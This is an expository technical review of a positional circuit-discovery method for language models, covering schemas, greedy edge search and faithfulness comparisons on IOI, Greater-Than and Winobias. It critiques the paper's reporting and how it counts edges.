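| Embedding to Duplicate Token Head's key | S1 | 0.5 |

A circuit made of the five top-scoring edges would include the edge between the MLPs at "store", which doesn't connect to the output, and would leave out the embedding, so it would have no path from the prompt to the answer.

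The greedy algorithm begins with the edge from the Name Mover Head to the logits, then works back to the S-Inhibition Head at END, the same head at S2, and the Duplicate Token Head at S2. The best available edge is then from the last MLP to the logits, so the algorithm adds that edge next. It then follows the Duplicate Token Head back to S1 and reaches the embedding. After seven steps, it has added every edge in the table except the one at "store", because the MLP that receives that edge is not in the circuit. The final step removes the last MLP because no edge in the circuit leads into it. The remaining six edges form one path from the first "John" to the model's prediction.

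The search starts from the final logits and needs cross-position edges to reach earlier tokens, because all the other edges stay at the same position. The final clean-up would have removed the edge that puzzled Ensign and Garriga-Alonso in their Mamba circuit, where a layer passed on information at the first name without receiving any.

The algorithm uses the absolute values of edge scores, so it can include components that make the correct answer less likely, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads. The finished circuit may also be smaller than $N$, because the clean-up removes nodes that have no path from an embedding. If the search in the example had stopped after five steps, the clean-up would have removed everything.

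Haklay and colleagues repeat a comparison of the greedy search with Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network. The resemblance is loose, because Dijkstra's algorithm compares the total length of each route, while the greedy search compares single edges. The greedy search may therefore be late to reach an important edge if it has to take a weak one first. If the S-Inhibition Head's value edge from S2 to END had a score of 0.1 instead of 1.0, the search would not reach the Duplicate Token Head, or the edge with a score of 0.8 at S2, until it had taken every other available edge above 0.1.

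The search can reach a node late, even if the total effect through it is large, when that effect is split across many outgoing edges. For example, an edge with a score of 0.8 might lead to a node with sixteen outgoing edges that each score 0.05. Errors in the scores can cause the same delay. If a head's attention is nearly all on one token, PEAP may underestimate the within-position edge that supplies the head's query, and everything that reaches the head only through that edge will enter the circuit late or not at all.

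## Aligning prompts of different lengths with schemas

PEAP scores edges on one prompt at a time, but a circuit should describe how a model handles a task across hundreds of prompts. Combining the scores requires knowing which tokens correspond across prompts. Haklay and colleagues match them with a schema, an ordered list of spans that divides every prompt in a dataset into the same parts. They also had a language model write schemas and label the prompts. Schemas allow positional circuits for prompts of different lengths, but the spans must come in the same order in every prompt. Summing over the tokens within a span also causes the same problems as summing over a whole prompt, on a smaller scale.

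### Token numbers and roles

The IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, counting punctuation. Another IOI prompt, "Then, Michael and Matthew had a long argument, and afterwards Matthew said to", has 15 and is adapted from an example in the PEAP paper.

Token 10 is the second "John" in the first prompt, which is the S2 role in the IOI circuit, but a comma in the second prompt. Token 14 is the last token of the first prompt, but "said" in the second. Averaging an S-Inhibition Head's edge from token 10 to token 14 over both prompts would therefore mix the connection that matters in the first prompt with one from a comma to "said" in the second. The edge that matters in the second prompt runs from token 13 to token 15, and the first prompt has no token 15.

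Prompts of equal length can still be misaligned. "Then, Jessica and Elizabeth went to the office. Jessica gave a drink to" also has 15 tokens, but the name is repeated at token 11 instead of token 13.

Haklay and colleagues describe two ways earlier researchers dealt with the problem. In full alignment, all the prompts come from a single template, as in Greater-Than. In partial alignment, researchers label a few roles that every prompt contains, as Wang and colleagues did with five roles for IOI. Those five roles were enough to describe the heads that Wang and colleagues had found. But an automated search considers every edge in the graph, and the faithfulness test must keep or ablate each one, so the remaining tokens need labels too. A schema extends partial alignment to the whole prompt.

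Schemas align different prompts, but the clean and counterfactual prompts within each pair must still have the same number of tokens. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a software library for finding and testing circuits. The library runs eight checks on a dataset before it starts the search, and one of them is that the prompts in each pair have equal token counts. The IOI counterfactuals meet this requirement because they replace one-token names with other one-token names.

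### From spans to an abstract graph

A span is a run of consecutive tokens that plays one role, and every token belongs to exactly one span. In a prompt about how long a war lasted, "war" could be the subject span. If the prompt were about the Black Plague instead, the subject span would be "Black Plague".

Haklay and colleagues use a schema of $k$ spans to define an abstract graph with the same structure as the model's graph for a prompt of $k$ tokens. Each component has one node per span, however many tokens the span contains. For GPT-2 small and nine spans, the counting formula for the unrolled graph gives 311,859 edges, compared with 500,234 and 539,205 in the real graphs of the two example prompts.

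Each edge in the abstract graph stands for a group of real edges in each prompt. For an abstract edge $e$ from component $u$ at span $a$ to component $v$ at span $b$, the group in prompt $x$ is

$$f_x(e) = \{(u_i, v_j) \in E_x \;:\; i \in a,\; j \in b\}$$

where $E_x$ is the set of edges in that prompt's real graph and $i$ and $j$ are token positions. Because only real edges count, the size of the group depends on the kind of edge:

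- An edge between two MLPs at a span of four tokens stands for four real edges, one at each token, since MLPs at different tokens have no direct connection.
- A head's value edge from a span of four tokens to a later span of three stands for twelve real edges, one for every pair of tokens.
- A head's value edge from a span of four tokens to itself stands for ten real edges, because each token can read from itself and from the earlier tokens in the span.

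The last case means that information can move between tokens inside a span without the abstract graph showing where it went.

To score an abstract edge, Haklay and colleagues add up the PEAP scores of its real edges in each prompt, then average the totals over the dataset $D$:

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

They then run the greedy search on the abstract graph, which gives an abstract circuit $C_S$. Faithfulness tests need a real model running on real tokens, so they convert the abstract circuit back into a circuit for each prompt by including every real edge that its edges stand for:

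$$C_x = \bigcup_{e \in C_S} f_x(e)$$

They ablate everything else in that prompt's graph and compare the result with the full model.

If every token is its own span, as in the twelve-span schema that Haklay and colleagues use for Greater-Than, the abstract graph is the same as the real one. If a single span covers the whole prompt, each within-position edge gets the sum of its scores over all tokens, as in EAP. Schemas between these extremes pool some positions and separate others.

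### Two prompts, nine spans

For IOI prompts in which the indirect object comes first, Haklay and colleagues wrote a schema by hand. It keeps the five roles from Wang and colleagues, with the final "to" as END, and adds four spans for the remaining tokens. The two example prompts divide as follows:

| Span | First prompt | Tokens | Second prompt | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | When | 1 | Then, | 1–2 |
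| IO | Mary | 2 | Michael | 3 |
| and | and | 3 | and | 4 |
| S1 | John | 4 | Matthew | 5 |
| S1+1 | went | 5 | had | 6 |
| action1 | to the store, | 6–9 | a long argument, and afterwards | 7–12 |
| S2 | John | 10 | Matthew | 13 |
| action2 | gave a drink | 11–13 | said | 14 |
| to | to | 14 | to | 15 |

The S-Inhibition Head's value edge from S2 to "to" now corresponds to the edge from token 10 to token 14 in the first prompt and the edge from token 13 to token 15 in the second. Averaging their scores makes sense because both edges have the same function.

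The next table shows the calculation for four abstract edges with invented scores. For the two edges that involve the action spans, every real edge has a score of −0.02.

| Abstract edge | First prompt: real edges and total | Second prompt: real edges and total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition Head's value edge, S2 to "to" | 1 edge, −1.2 | 1 edge, −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Duplicate Token Head to S-Inhibition Head's value, at S2 | 1 edge, −0.9 | 1 edge, −0.7 | −0.8 |
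| Another head's value edge, action1 to action2 | 12 edges, −0.24 | 6 edges, −0.12 | −0.18 |
| One MLP to a later MLP, at action1 | 4 edges, −0.08 | 6 edges, −0.12 | −0.10 |

Suppose the search includes all four abstract edges in its circuit. These convert back to 18 real edges in the first prompt and 14 in the second. Circuit size therefore varies between prompts, and Haklay and colleagues report the average, which is 16 here.

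### Writing a schema with a language model

Writing a schema by hand takes knowledge of the task and, ideally, of how the model solves it. Labelling the prompts is also tedious if they don't come from a few known templates. Haklay and colleagues therefore built an automated pipeline around a large language model, which is separate from the model whose circuit they want to find:

1. Draw three groups of five prompts from the dataset, and have the language model draft a schema for each group.
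2. Show it all fifteen prompts and the three drafts, and have it merge the drafts into one schema.
3. Have it apply the merged schema to each of the fifteen prompts. If the result breaks a formal rule, explain the error and let it try again, up to three attempts in total.
4. If the schema works for at least 80% of the fifteen prompts, keep it. Otherwise, report the problems and start again.
5. Have the language model apply the schema to every prompt in the full dataset, one prompt at a time.

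The rule in the fourth step is ambiguous at exactly 80%. In the appendix, a schema is rejected if it fails on 20% or more of the prompts and accepted if it works on 80% or more, so a schema that works on twelve of the fifteen prompts meets both conditions.

Haklay and colleagues give no worked examples in their instructions because they do not want to influence the choice of spans, but they require the last token to have its own span. For one set of five IOI prompts, the language model produced a schema with ten spans. These included a separate span for each name, one for the "and" between the first two names, and one called "Time Transition" for words such as "afterwards".

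The prompt about Jessica and Elizabeth has no such words, so its "Time Transition" span would be empty. The pipeline first treats an empty span as an error and accepts it only if several attempts fail to fill it. Empty spans pull the average scores toward zero because the formula divides by the number of prompts in the whole dataset. If a role occurs in one out of five prompts and an edge there scores −1.0 each time, the average is −0.2. The search may then miss an edge that matters a lot in some prompts.

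### Marking the tokens that matter

A language model that reads only the prompts will divide them by grammar and meaning, which may not match how the model under study uses the tokens. In another example from the paper, the schema has a span called "Primary Subjects", which covers "Jason and Crystal" in a prompt that ends "Jason gave a kiss to". The span contains both the right answer, "Crystal", and the wrong one, "Jason", so its total score combines scores that may have opposite signs.

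To prevent this, Haklay and colleagues can attach a mask to each prompt that marks the important tokens. They score a token by multiplying its embedding $e_t$, entry by entry, with the gradient of the metric at that embedding, and taking the length of the resulting vector:

$$s(t) = \lVert e_t \odot \nabla_{e_t} M(x) \rVert$$

This method is called input-times-gradient. The score is high if the metric is sensitive to the token's embedding. A softmax then turns the scores for a prompt of $n$ tokens into shares that add up to one, and the mask marks every token whose share is above $1/n$:

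$$m(t) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \frac{e^{s(t)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s(i)}} > \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{otherwise } m(t) = 0$$

Suppose that in a 14-token prompt one token scores 2, three score 1 and ten score 0. The threshold is 1/14, or 7.1%. The softmax gives the top token a share of 29% and the three middle tokens about 11% each, so the mask marks all four. If the top token scores 4 instead, the shares of the middle tokens fall to 3.7% and the mask marks only the top one. A single high-scoring token can therefore exclude others from the mask even when their scores stay the same. The mask also depends on the scale of the metric, because multiplying all the scores by the same number changes the shares.

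The language model receives the masks for all five prompts in a group. It is instructed to give a marked token its own span only if the same role is marked in many of the prompts, which should reduce the influence of odd results in single prompts.

In the masks that Haklay and colleagues print for five IOI prompts, all three name tokens are always marked, but the "and" after the first name is marked in only two prompts. That "and" is the S1+1 token, where the Previous Token Heads act in the hand-found circuit. The final "to", where the Name Mover Heads write the answer, is never marked. The mask measures how much the metric depends on which word is at a position, and "to" carries little information about the answer. Much of the computation can still happen there, which may be why the instructions have a separate rule about the last token.

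Haklay and colleagues also tried patching each token's embedding and adding up node scores at each position. Both alternatives led to similar schemas but needed replacement activations from a second dataset, whereas input-times-gradient needs only the original prompts.

### How well the pipeline labels prompts

Haklay and colleagues evaluate the labels for validity and correctness. A labelling is valid if it includes every span in the schema, in order and with no extra ones, each token belongs to exactly one span, and the tokens in each span are consecutive. A program can check validity. To measure correctness, a person applies the same schema to each template by hand, and the score is the share of spans that match, averaged over prompts.

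The pipeline removes prompts with invalid labels. It keeps those with valid but incorrect labels, since no program can identify them in a general dataset. A run counts as successful if at least 90% of the prompts have valid labels. To compare circuits from different runs fairly, Haklay and colleagues evaluate them only on prompts that are valid in every run.

They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, to write and apply the schemas. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, also from 2024, did not produce enough valid labels.

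Besides IOI and Greater-Than, the experiments used prompts based on Winobias, a 2018 benchmark for gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to. In a typical prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model must then name the person "she" refers to. In the table, ABBA and BABA are the two orders of names in IOI. The correct answer is the first person mentioned in Winobias-I and the second in Winobias-II. Haklay and colleagues ran the pipeline three times in each setting. All figures are percentages.

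| Model under study | Task | Mask | Validity, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Validity in main results | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI ABBA | No | 48.1 | 92.4 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 88.3 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI ABBA | Yes | 88.5 | 98.7 | 65.2 | 98.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI BABA | No | 87.2 | 55.1 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 91.7 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI BABA | Yes | 98.4 | 87.5 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 88.5 |
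| GPT-2 small | Greater-Than | No | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-Than | Yes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | IOI ABBA | No | 99.9 | 96.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | IOI ABBA | Yes | 95.1 | 88.1 | 92.9 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | IOI BABA | No | 96.1 | 62.6 | 77.9 | 95.1 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | IOI BABA | Yes | 98.2 | 96.9 | 95.4 | 98.2 | 92.3 |
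| Llama-3-8B | Winobias-I | No | 98.5 | 96.0 | 77.6 | 98.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Winobias-I | Yes | 96.5 | 71.4 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Winobias-II | No | 76.6 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Winobias-II | Yes | 58.7 | 98.2 | 93.5 | 98.2 | 95.4 |

Validity ranged from 48.1% to 100%. Of the 42 runs, 28 reached 90%, including at least one in every setting. This supports Haklay and colleagues' claim that three runs are usually enough. A researcher who ran the pipeline only once would have had about a one in three chance of falling short of 90%, and a higher chance on IOI with GPT-2 small, where only five of the twelve runs reached it.

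The paper is inconsistent about which run produced its main results. The text gives the run with the highest validity, but the caption to the figures for separate runs gives the first. The text is probably right, because the first run fell short of 90% in five of the fourteen settings and so would have failed the paper's own test. The validity in the main results also matches that of the best run in eleven settings. Two of the three exceptions, both for IOI with Llama-3-8B, would match too if 96.1 and 95.1 were swapped, which suggests a copying error. The other exception is IOI BABA with a mask on GPT-2 small, where the main results give the third run's 93.7% although the first run reached 98.4%.

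The 90% rule limits how many prompts a run can lose, but not which ones. IOI has 15 templates, so each accounts for about 7% of the prompts. If the language model makes the same mistake on every prompt from one template, the run can lose that whole template and still pass.

Correctness ranged from 81.5% to 100%. A misplaced boundary makes both adjacent spans differ from the human labels, so in a schema with ten spans, a score of 88% would correspond to slightly more than one misplaced boundary for every two prompts. The harm depends on where the error occurs. Moving a comma from one action span to the next probably changes very little, but adding a verb to the S2 span would combine the scores of two tokens that the circuit should keep separate.

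The mask had no consistent effect on correctness, which rose in three of the seven combinations of model and task, fell in three and stayed at 100% in one. This is unsurprising, because the mask is meant to improve the choice of spans rather than how accurately the language model applies them.

A schema that is easy to apply can still be a poor choice. On Greater-Than, Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled every prompt correctly with and without the mask. The schema generated without the mask put both tokens of the start year in one span. A circuit that includes a within-position edge at this span must include it at both tokens, even though such edges always score zero at the first token. The schema generated with the mask put the two tokens in separate spans, as the human schema does.

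### One order for all spans

A schema's spans must appear in the same order in every prompt. In the IOI dataset, half the prompts that the templates can produce break this rule for any schema that puts the first two names in separate spans. The indirect object comes first in ABBA prompts, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and second in BABA prompts, such as the same sentence with Mary giving the drink.

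Order matters because attention is causal. In an ABBA prompt, a head at S1 can read from IO, so the graph has edges from IO to S1 and none in the other direction. A BABA prompt has edges from S1 to IO instead. Because the two abstract graphs differ, Haklay and colleagues wrote two schemas, split the data into two datasets and found a separate circuit for each.

The "Primary Subjects" schema puts both names in one span, which would allow a single circuit for both name orders. Haklay and colleagues point out that this mixes the signals from IO and S1. This is a serious drawback in IOI, where the model has to tell the two names apart.

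The circuit found by hand does not have this problem, because its main connections between positions run in the same direction in both orders. S1 always comes before S1+1, S1+1 before S2, and S2 and IO before END. Only edges that connect IO with S1 or S1+1 change direction. Researchers could average the edges that both orders share and treat the others separately, but the abstract graph does not allow this. Haklay and colleagues suggest that future work might relax the ordering rule.

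Keeping the two orders apart can also be useful, because a researcher who combines them from the start cannot see whether the model handles them differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) deliberately treats ABBA and BABA as separate variants of IOI, two of 32 dataset variants it builds to study how changes in complexity, syntax or subject matter affect circuits. The schema method, however, requires this separation, so a dataset with ten different sentence structures would need ten schemas and ten circuits.

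### Sums within spans and across prompts

A schema separates the scores of different roles but still adds signed scores within each span, so positive and negative scores can cancel, as they do in EAP. In the human IOI schema, the five roles from the circuit found by hand are single tokens, so this cancellation can only affect the prefix and the two action spans.

As in EAP, scores can also cancel across prompts, because the search takes absolute values only after averaging.

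How often this happens depends partly on the metric. In IOI, an edge that helps the model should have a negative score in most prompts. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* had a harder case, because its metric was the rating a model gives a text and its prompt pairs worked in both directions. Suppose an edge carries information about quality. Patching it with activations from a worse text might lower the expected rating by 1, and patching it with activations from a better text might raise it by 1. The average would be zero, although the edge matters both times. The paper therefore corrects for the direction of each pair before combining the scores.

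Summing can also overestimate an edge's importance, as in EAP, and here this may favour long spans. In the first example prompt, a head's value edge from action1 to action2 sums twelve real scores, while its edge from S2 to "to" has only one. If the errors in the twelve scores are independent, the error in their sum is typically about 3.5 times the error in one score.

The effect would be far greater in ordinary text. The 300-token passages that Conmy and colleagues used to study induction contain a repeated pair of tokens. A five-span schema could divide each passage into the text before the pair, the pair's first token, its second token, the text after the pair, and the repeated first token. With 100 tokens before the pair and 197 after it, a head's value edge from the earlier text to the later text would add up 19,700 real scores. The edge that induction requires, from the pair's second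 token to the repeated first token, would have one.

The sum is still the right estimate of the effect of patching the whole group of edges together, as it is for a pooled edge in EAP. Dividing it by the number of real edges would put long spans at a disadvantage, because one important edge among twelve would lose most of its score. Summing absolute values would prevent cancellation but favor long spans even more, because small errors could no longer offset one another.

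This problem shows up in the reported circuit sizes. An edge between long spans takes one step in the search, but Haklay and colleagues count all its real edges when they report size. If the search picks too many such edges, the positional circuit will look larger than it needs to be.

### Choosing the spans

Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that schemas have no gold standard, and that researchers cannot tell in advance which kind will give small and faithful circuits. Correctness does not help, because it compares two applications of the same schema. The researchers can test the schema itself only by finding a circuit with it and measuring how faithful the circuit is for its size.

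Haklay and colleagues' human schema for IOI had an unusual advantage because it gives single-token spans to the roles that Wang and colleagues had already found to matter in GPT-2 small. Researchers studying a new task will not have a list of important roles to start from. Even for IOI, those roles may suit another model less well. Haklay and colleagues suggest this is one reason the automated schemas did slightly better than the human one on Llama-3-8B, and they recommend designing a schema for each combination of task and model.

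Finer spans let a circuit distinguish more positions, and they reduce both cancellation and the number of real edges that each abstract edge represents. But each span must have the same meaning in every prompt. The phrases "to the store," and "a long argument, and afterwards" can share a span called action1, even though their tokens can't be matched one to one. The finished circuit also can't show differences between tokens in the same span. If a head matters at "store" but not at "the", the circuit will include it at both, and a researcher would have to split the span and run the search again to detect the difference.

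## How positional and pooled circuits compare

Haklay and colleagues compared positional and pooled circuits on two models and three tasks. In each case, the positional circuits needed fewer edges to reproduce the model's behavior. This advantage is believable, but its size is hard to judge because counting edges favors positional circuits and the experiments do not separate the benefit of choosing positions from that of ranking edges better.

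### Models, tasks and prompts

Researchers judged the automated methods of 2023 mainly by how many edges of a hand-found circuit they recovered, and a positional circuit could not beat a pooled one on that test. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) argued that researchers should compare circuits by faithfulness instead of overlap. Haklay and colleagues did so, building circuits of many sizes and plotting each one's faithfulness. For every task, they used 500 prompts to find the circuits and another 500 to test them.

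| Task | Model | Prompts they kept | Replacement activations | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B | Those the model answers correctly | From prompts with three unrelated names | Logit difference between the two names |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Those the model answers with a valid year | From prompts whose start year ends in 01 | Probability of valid years minus invalid years |
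| Winobias | Llama-3-8B | Those the model gets wrong because of a stereotype | Averages over 16 examples | Logit difference between the two professions |

GPT-2 small answered 92.5% of the ABBA prompts and 87.1% of the BABA prompts correctly, compared with 71.7% and 73.4% for Llama-3-8B. The IOI circuits for Llama-3-8B describe only the prompts that the model answers correctly, so they leave out more than a quarter of the prompts.

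Llama-3-8B scored 0% on Greater-Than. Each prompt ends with a two-digit token, and the correct answer is another two-digit token. Llama's tokenizer splits years into three digits and one, so this sequence presumably never appeared in its training data. The model predicted whitespace and gave the right answers a low probability. Since there was no correct behavior for a circuit to explain, Haklay and colleagues ran this task only on GPT-2 small.

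For Winobias, Haklay and colleagues used 33 pairs of sentence templates whose meaning determines whom the pronoun refers to, whatever the two professions are. In "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", "she" must be the doctor, since the person giving apples away is the one with too many. If the sentence ends "because she might like them", "she" must be the nurse. The researchers added "The pronoun she refers to the" to each prompt and checked which profession the model named next.

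Llama-3-8B gave the right answer much more often when it fitted the stereotype. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Pronoun | Right answer | Fits the stereotype | Goes against the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | First person | 81.6 | 34.5 |
| she | Second person | 75.9 | 29.2 |
| he | First person | 79.2 | 51.9 |
| he | Second person | 61.7 | 35.8 |

The main experiment used the prompts with "she" in which the right answer is the first person mentioned and goes against the stereotype. To find the components responsible for the biased answer, Haklay and colleagues kept only the prompts that the model got wrong.

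The researchers replaced ablated activations with averages over examples of all four types, which pair either pronoun with a right answer that fits the stereotype or goes against it. They chose this counterfactual because changing "she" to "he", for example, would isolate only the components that respond to gender, not the whole circuit for working out what a pronoun refers to.

### What the curves show

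Haklay and colleagues plot faithfulness against the number of edges in the circuit. For GPT-2 small, the marked sizes run from 32 to 131,072 edges, each eight times the last. For Llama-3-8B, they run from 2,048 to about 8.4 million, each sixteen times the last. On these scales, even a modest horizontal gap between two curves is a large difference in circuit size.

The paper reports that positional circuits on Greater-Than were about as faithful as pooled circuits but had "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges", and that on the other tasks they reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes. It has no table of values, so it gives no exact figure for the gap. Positional circuits had the advantage in both models, and on IOI with Llama-3-8B, every type of schema gave better circuits than pooling did.

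The curves for different tasks start at different heights because a circuit with no edges doesn't always score zero. In IOI, ablating everything leaves the model with three unrelated names, so it should barely favor "Mary" over "John", and soft faithfulness should be near zero. In Greater-Than, ablating everything makes the model behave as if the start year were 1701, which should give a negative score. When Hanna and colleagues swapped the two prompts in the test of their hand-found circuit, it scored about −0.45 times the full model's score. The vertical axis for soft faithfulness on this task goes down to −0.5, which suggests that the smallest circuits started at a similar level. A soft score of 0.5 therefore represents a bigger recovery on Greater-Than than on IOI.

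### Small circuits that answer correctly

The soft faithfulness curves for Winobias first fall well below zero and then rise. On these prompts, the full model gives the wrong profession a higher logit than the right one. Suppose the right answer is "doctor" and the full model gives "nurse" a logit that is 1 higher. Its logit difference, right minus wrong, is then −1. A circuit that gives "doctor" a logit 2 higher than "nurse" has a logit difference of +2 and a soft faithfulness of −2. The vertical axes extend to between −1.5 and −3, so some small circuits apparently favored the right answer by a larger margin than the full model favored the wrong one.

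Haklay and colleagues confirmed this by counting how often each circuit predicted the right profession. Circuits near the lowest point of the curves often did so, although the full model was wrong on all of these prompts. As the circuits grew, they shifted to the biased answer. This pattern was stronger in the positional circuits. The researchers suggest that the circuits contain components that affect both answers at once, but they did not examine the components.

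The choice of prompts probably contributes. The model gets many of the other prompts right, so it has some ability to work out the pronoun from the sentence's meaning. On the prompts it got wrong, the stereotype may have outweighed that ability. The greedy search ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores, so if the edges that support the right answer have the largest scores, they enter the circuit first. The edges that carry the stereotype could have smaller scores spread over more places, in which case the search would add them later. Checking which edges enter at each circuit size could test this.

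Winobias is a poor task for comparing methods by soft faithfulness because the score falls before it rises as the circuit grows. There is no single size at which the circuit becomes good, and a method that finds important edges sooner may score worse at small sizes. Accuracy would also mislead here, because a researcher who checked only whether the circuit answers correctly would prefer a small circuit that does the opposite of what the model does.

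### Human and automated schemas

Haklay and colleagues compared human-written schemas with automated ones, which a language model wrote with and without the masks of important tokens. The automated schemas look better in the main text than in the appendix, which covers all three runs of the pipeline and both name orders in IOI.

| Model and task | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | The schema with masks matched the human one. The schema without masks did worse at small sizes and better at large ones. | The trends were consistent across runs. |
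| GPT-2 small, IOI | The automated schemas closely matched the human one. | The differences between schemas shrank in some runs. |
| Llama-3-8B, IOI | The automated schemas did slightly better than the human one. | There was no apparent significant difference. |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias | Masks consistently helped, and made the automated schema comparable to the human one. | The human schema was generally best on predicted tokens, but the shape of the curves made it hard to pick a winner. |

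The disagreement over Llama-3-8B matters because it is the basis for Haklay and colleagues' advice to tailor schemas to each model. That may be good advice, but their evidence for it is a slight difference in one run, which they do not regard as significant across all the runs. They also do not describe a statistical test for any of these comparisons between curves.

Haklay and colleagues credit the masks with a significant boost in the main text, but this also looks less certain in the appendix. On IOI with GPT-2 small, the three kinds of schema were closer together in one of the three ABBA runs and two of the three BABA runs, and their soft faithfulness was generally similar. The masks made a clear difference on Greater-Than, but the schema without them, which kept the start year in one span, gave more faithful circuits at larger sizes. Haklay and colleagues do not explain why.

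Every kind of schema outperformed pooled circuits, so the advantage of separating positions does not seem to depend on finding the ideal spans. This is reassuring for new tasks, which have no hand-found circuit to guide the choice of spans.

### What counts as one edge

The size of the gap between positional and pooled circuits depends on how researchers count a pooled circuit's edges. Haklay and colleagues do not state their rule, but they presumably counted each pooled edge once per token, because they measure schema circuits by their real edges in each prompt and plot both kinds of circuit on one axis. The axis for GPT-2 small is consistent with this, since it extends to at least 131,072 edges, four times as many as the folded graph contains.

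Under this rule, a pooled edge in a Greater-Than prompt counts as twelve edges. Suppose a pooled circuit has 100 edges, each of which matters at only one token. It would count as 1,200 edges, while a positional circuit that included each edge only at the token where it matters would count as 100, even though both circuits involve the same components.

Edges between token positions add to the uncertainty. EAP does not score them, so a pooled circuit cannot include some and exclude others. If Haklay and colleagues counted all of a head's cross-position edges whenever the pooled circuit included that head, each head would add 234 edges in a twelve-token prompt. A pooled circuit with 100 connections and 20 heads would then have 5,880 edges instead of 1,200. This way of counting could explain a large part of the reported gap.

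Counting edges per token is a reasonable way to measure how much of the model's computation the task needs. If the prediction survives ablating eleven of an edge's twelve copies, those eleven were unnecessary. Counting per token is less reasonable for judging which circuit gives the simpler account. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work that measures a circuit's simplicity by its description length, the amount of information needed to specify it. A positional circuit has fewer edges, but specifying each one takes more information because it comes from a larger graph.

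One simple measure is the number of bits needed to pick out $k$ edges from a graph of $N$:

$$L = \log_2 \binom{N}{k}$$

For Greater-Than, the folded graph has 32,491 edges and the unrolled graph has 423,588. This gives the following figures for circuits of roughly the size in the example:

| Circuit | Choices | Edges, counted per token | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 100 | 1,200 | 974 bits |
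| Positional | 100 | 100 | 1,344 bits |
| Positional | 70 | 70 | 976 bits |

When each circuit is specified by 100 choices, the positional circuit has one-twelfth as many edges as the pooled circuit but takes 38% more information to describe. Their descriptions would be equally long if the positional circuit had only about 70 edges, one-seventeenth of the pooled circuit's 1,200. If the pooled count also includes the cross-position edges of 20 heads, equally long descriptions would require a ratio of 84 pooled edges to one positional edge.

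Taken literally, "orders of magnitude" means a factor of at least a hundred, which would make the positional circuits simpler than the pooled ones under either rule. If the real factor is closer to ten or twenty, they may be no simpler. A plot of faithfulness against description length for each task would show which is the case.

Edge counts can overstate the complexity of a schema circuit when spans are long, because a single choice may count as many real edges. They also leave out the schema itself and the method for labelling new prompts, both of which the circuit needs, so they can understate its complexity too.

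### Better ranking or finer choice

A positional circuit can outperform a pooled one for two reasons. It can leave out an edge at tokens where the edge does nothing. It also comes from a ranking that scores each edge separately at each token, so positive and negative scores don't cancel. The experiments change both at once, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

A pooled baseline that ranked edges by the sum of their absolute scores would help separate them. Haklay and colleagues computed this ranking for IOI when they measured cancellation, but published no faithfulness curve for circuits built from it. The pooled curves in the comparison come from Syed and colleagues' method, which sums signed scores.

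Ranking edges by the sum of their absolute effects across tokens would not necessarily give better pooled circuits, because the signed sum is the right estimate of the effect of ablating a single edge at every token. But when a search removes thousands of edges together, an edge's effects at different tokens may no longer cancel out, and an edge that looked dispensable may matter.

Another experiment would start with a pooled circuit and remove each connection at the tokens where it scores lowest. If the circuit shrank a lot without losing faithfulness, the gain would come from choosing positions, because the list of connections would stay the same. The reverse experiment would take every connection that appears anywhere in a positional circuit and include it at all tokens. This would show whether the positional scores had identified better connections.

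The positional and pooled circuits may also have been built differently. Haklay and colleagues built the positional circuits with the greedy search that works backwards from the logits, whereas Syed and colleagues kept the edges with the largest scores. The description of the pooled baseline does not make clear which method it used. If it kept the edges with the largest scores, part of its edge budget might have gone to edges with no path to the output.

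Studies of pooled circuits show that faithfulness at a given size can differ greatly even when methods treat positions the same way. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov found that circuits from EAP-IG were more faithful than circuits from EAP. Both kinds overlapped heavily with reference circuits that researchers had found by causal interventions, so measuring overlap did not show the improvement from EAP-IG's better score. In the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, ACDC circuits were far more accurate than EAP-IG circuits of the same size.

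Even so, choosing positions probably accounts for a good part of the gap. The circuits found by hand for IOI and Greater-Than use most heads at only one or two tokens, so a method that must keep each edge at every position will include many useless edges. How much of the gap remains after controlling for the ranking is an open question.

### Sensitivity to the ablation

Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers run the test. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. Three ablated at specific tokens and three at all tokens. The seventh, the docstring study, looked for its circuit at specific tokens but tested it at all tokens.

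Miller and colleagues got lower scores for the hand-found IOI circuit when they ignored positions, even though a circuit that keeps its components at every token leaves more of the model intact. A lower score can mean a closer match to the full model, because the circuit with edges at specific positions typically favored the right name more strongly than the full model does. A drop from 150% to 110%, for example, would be a closer match. The edges added at other positions may include some that make the right answer less likely, which the full model also has. In contrast, the docstring circuit's score dropped sharply when the test respected the positions that the circuit specifies.

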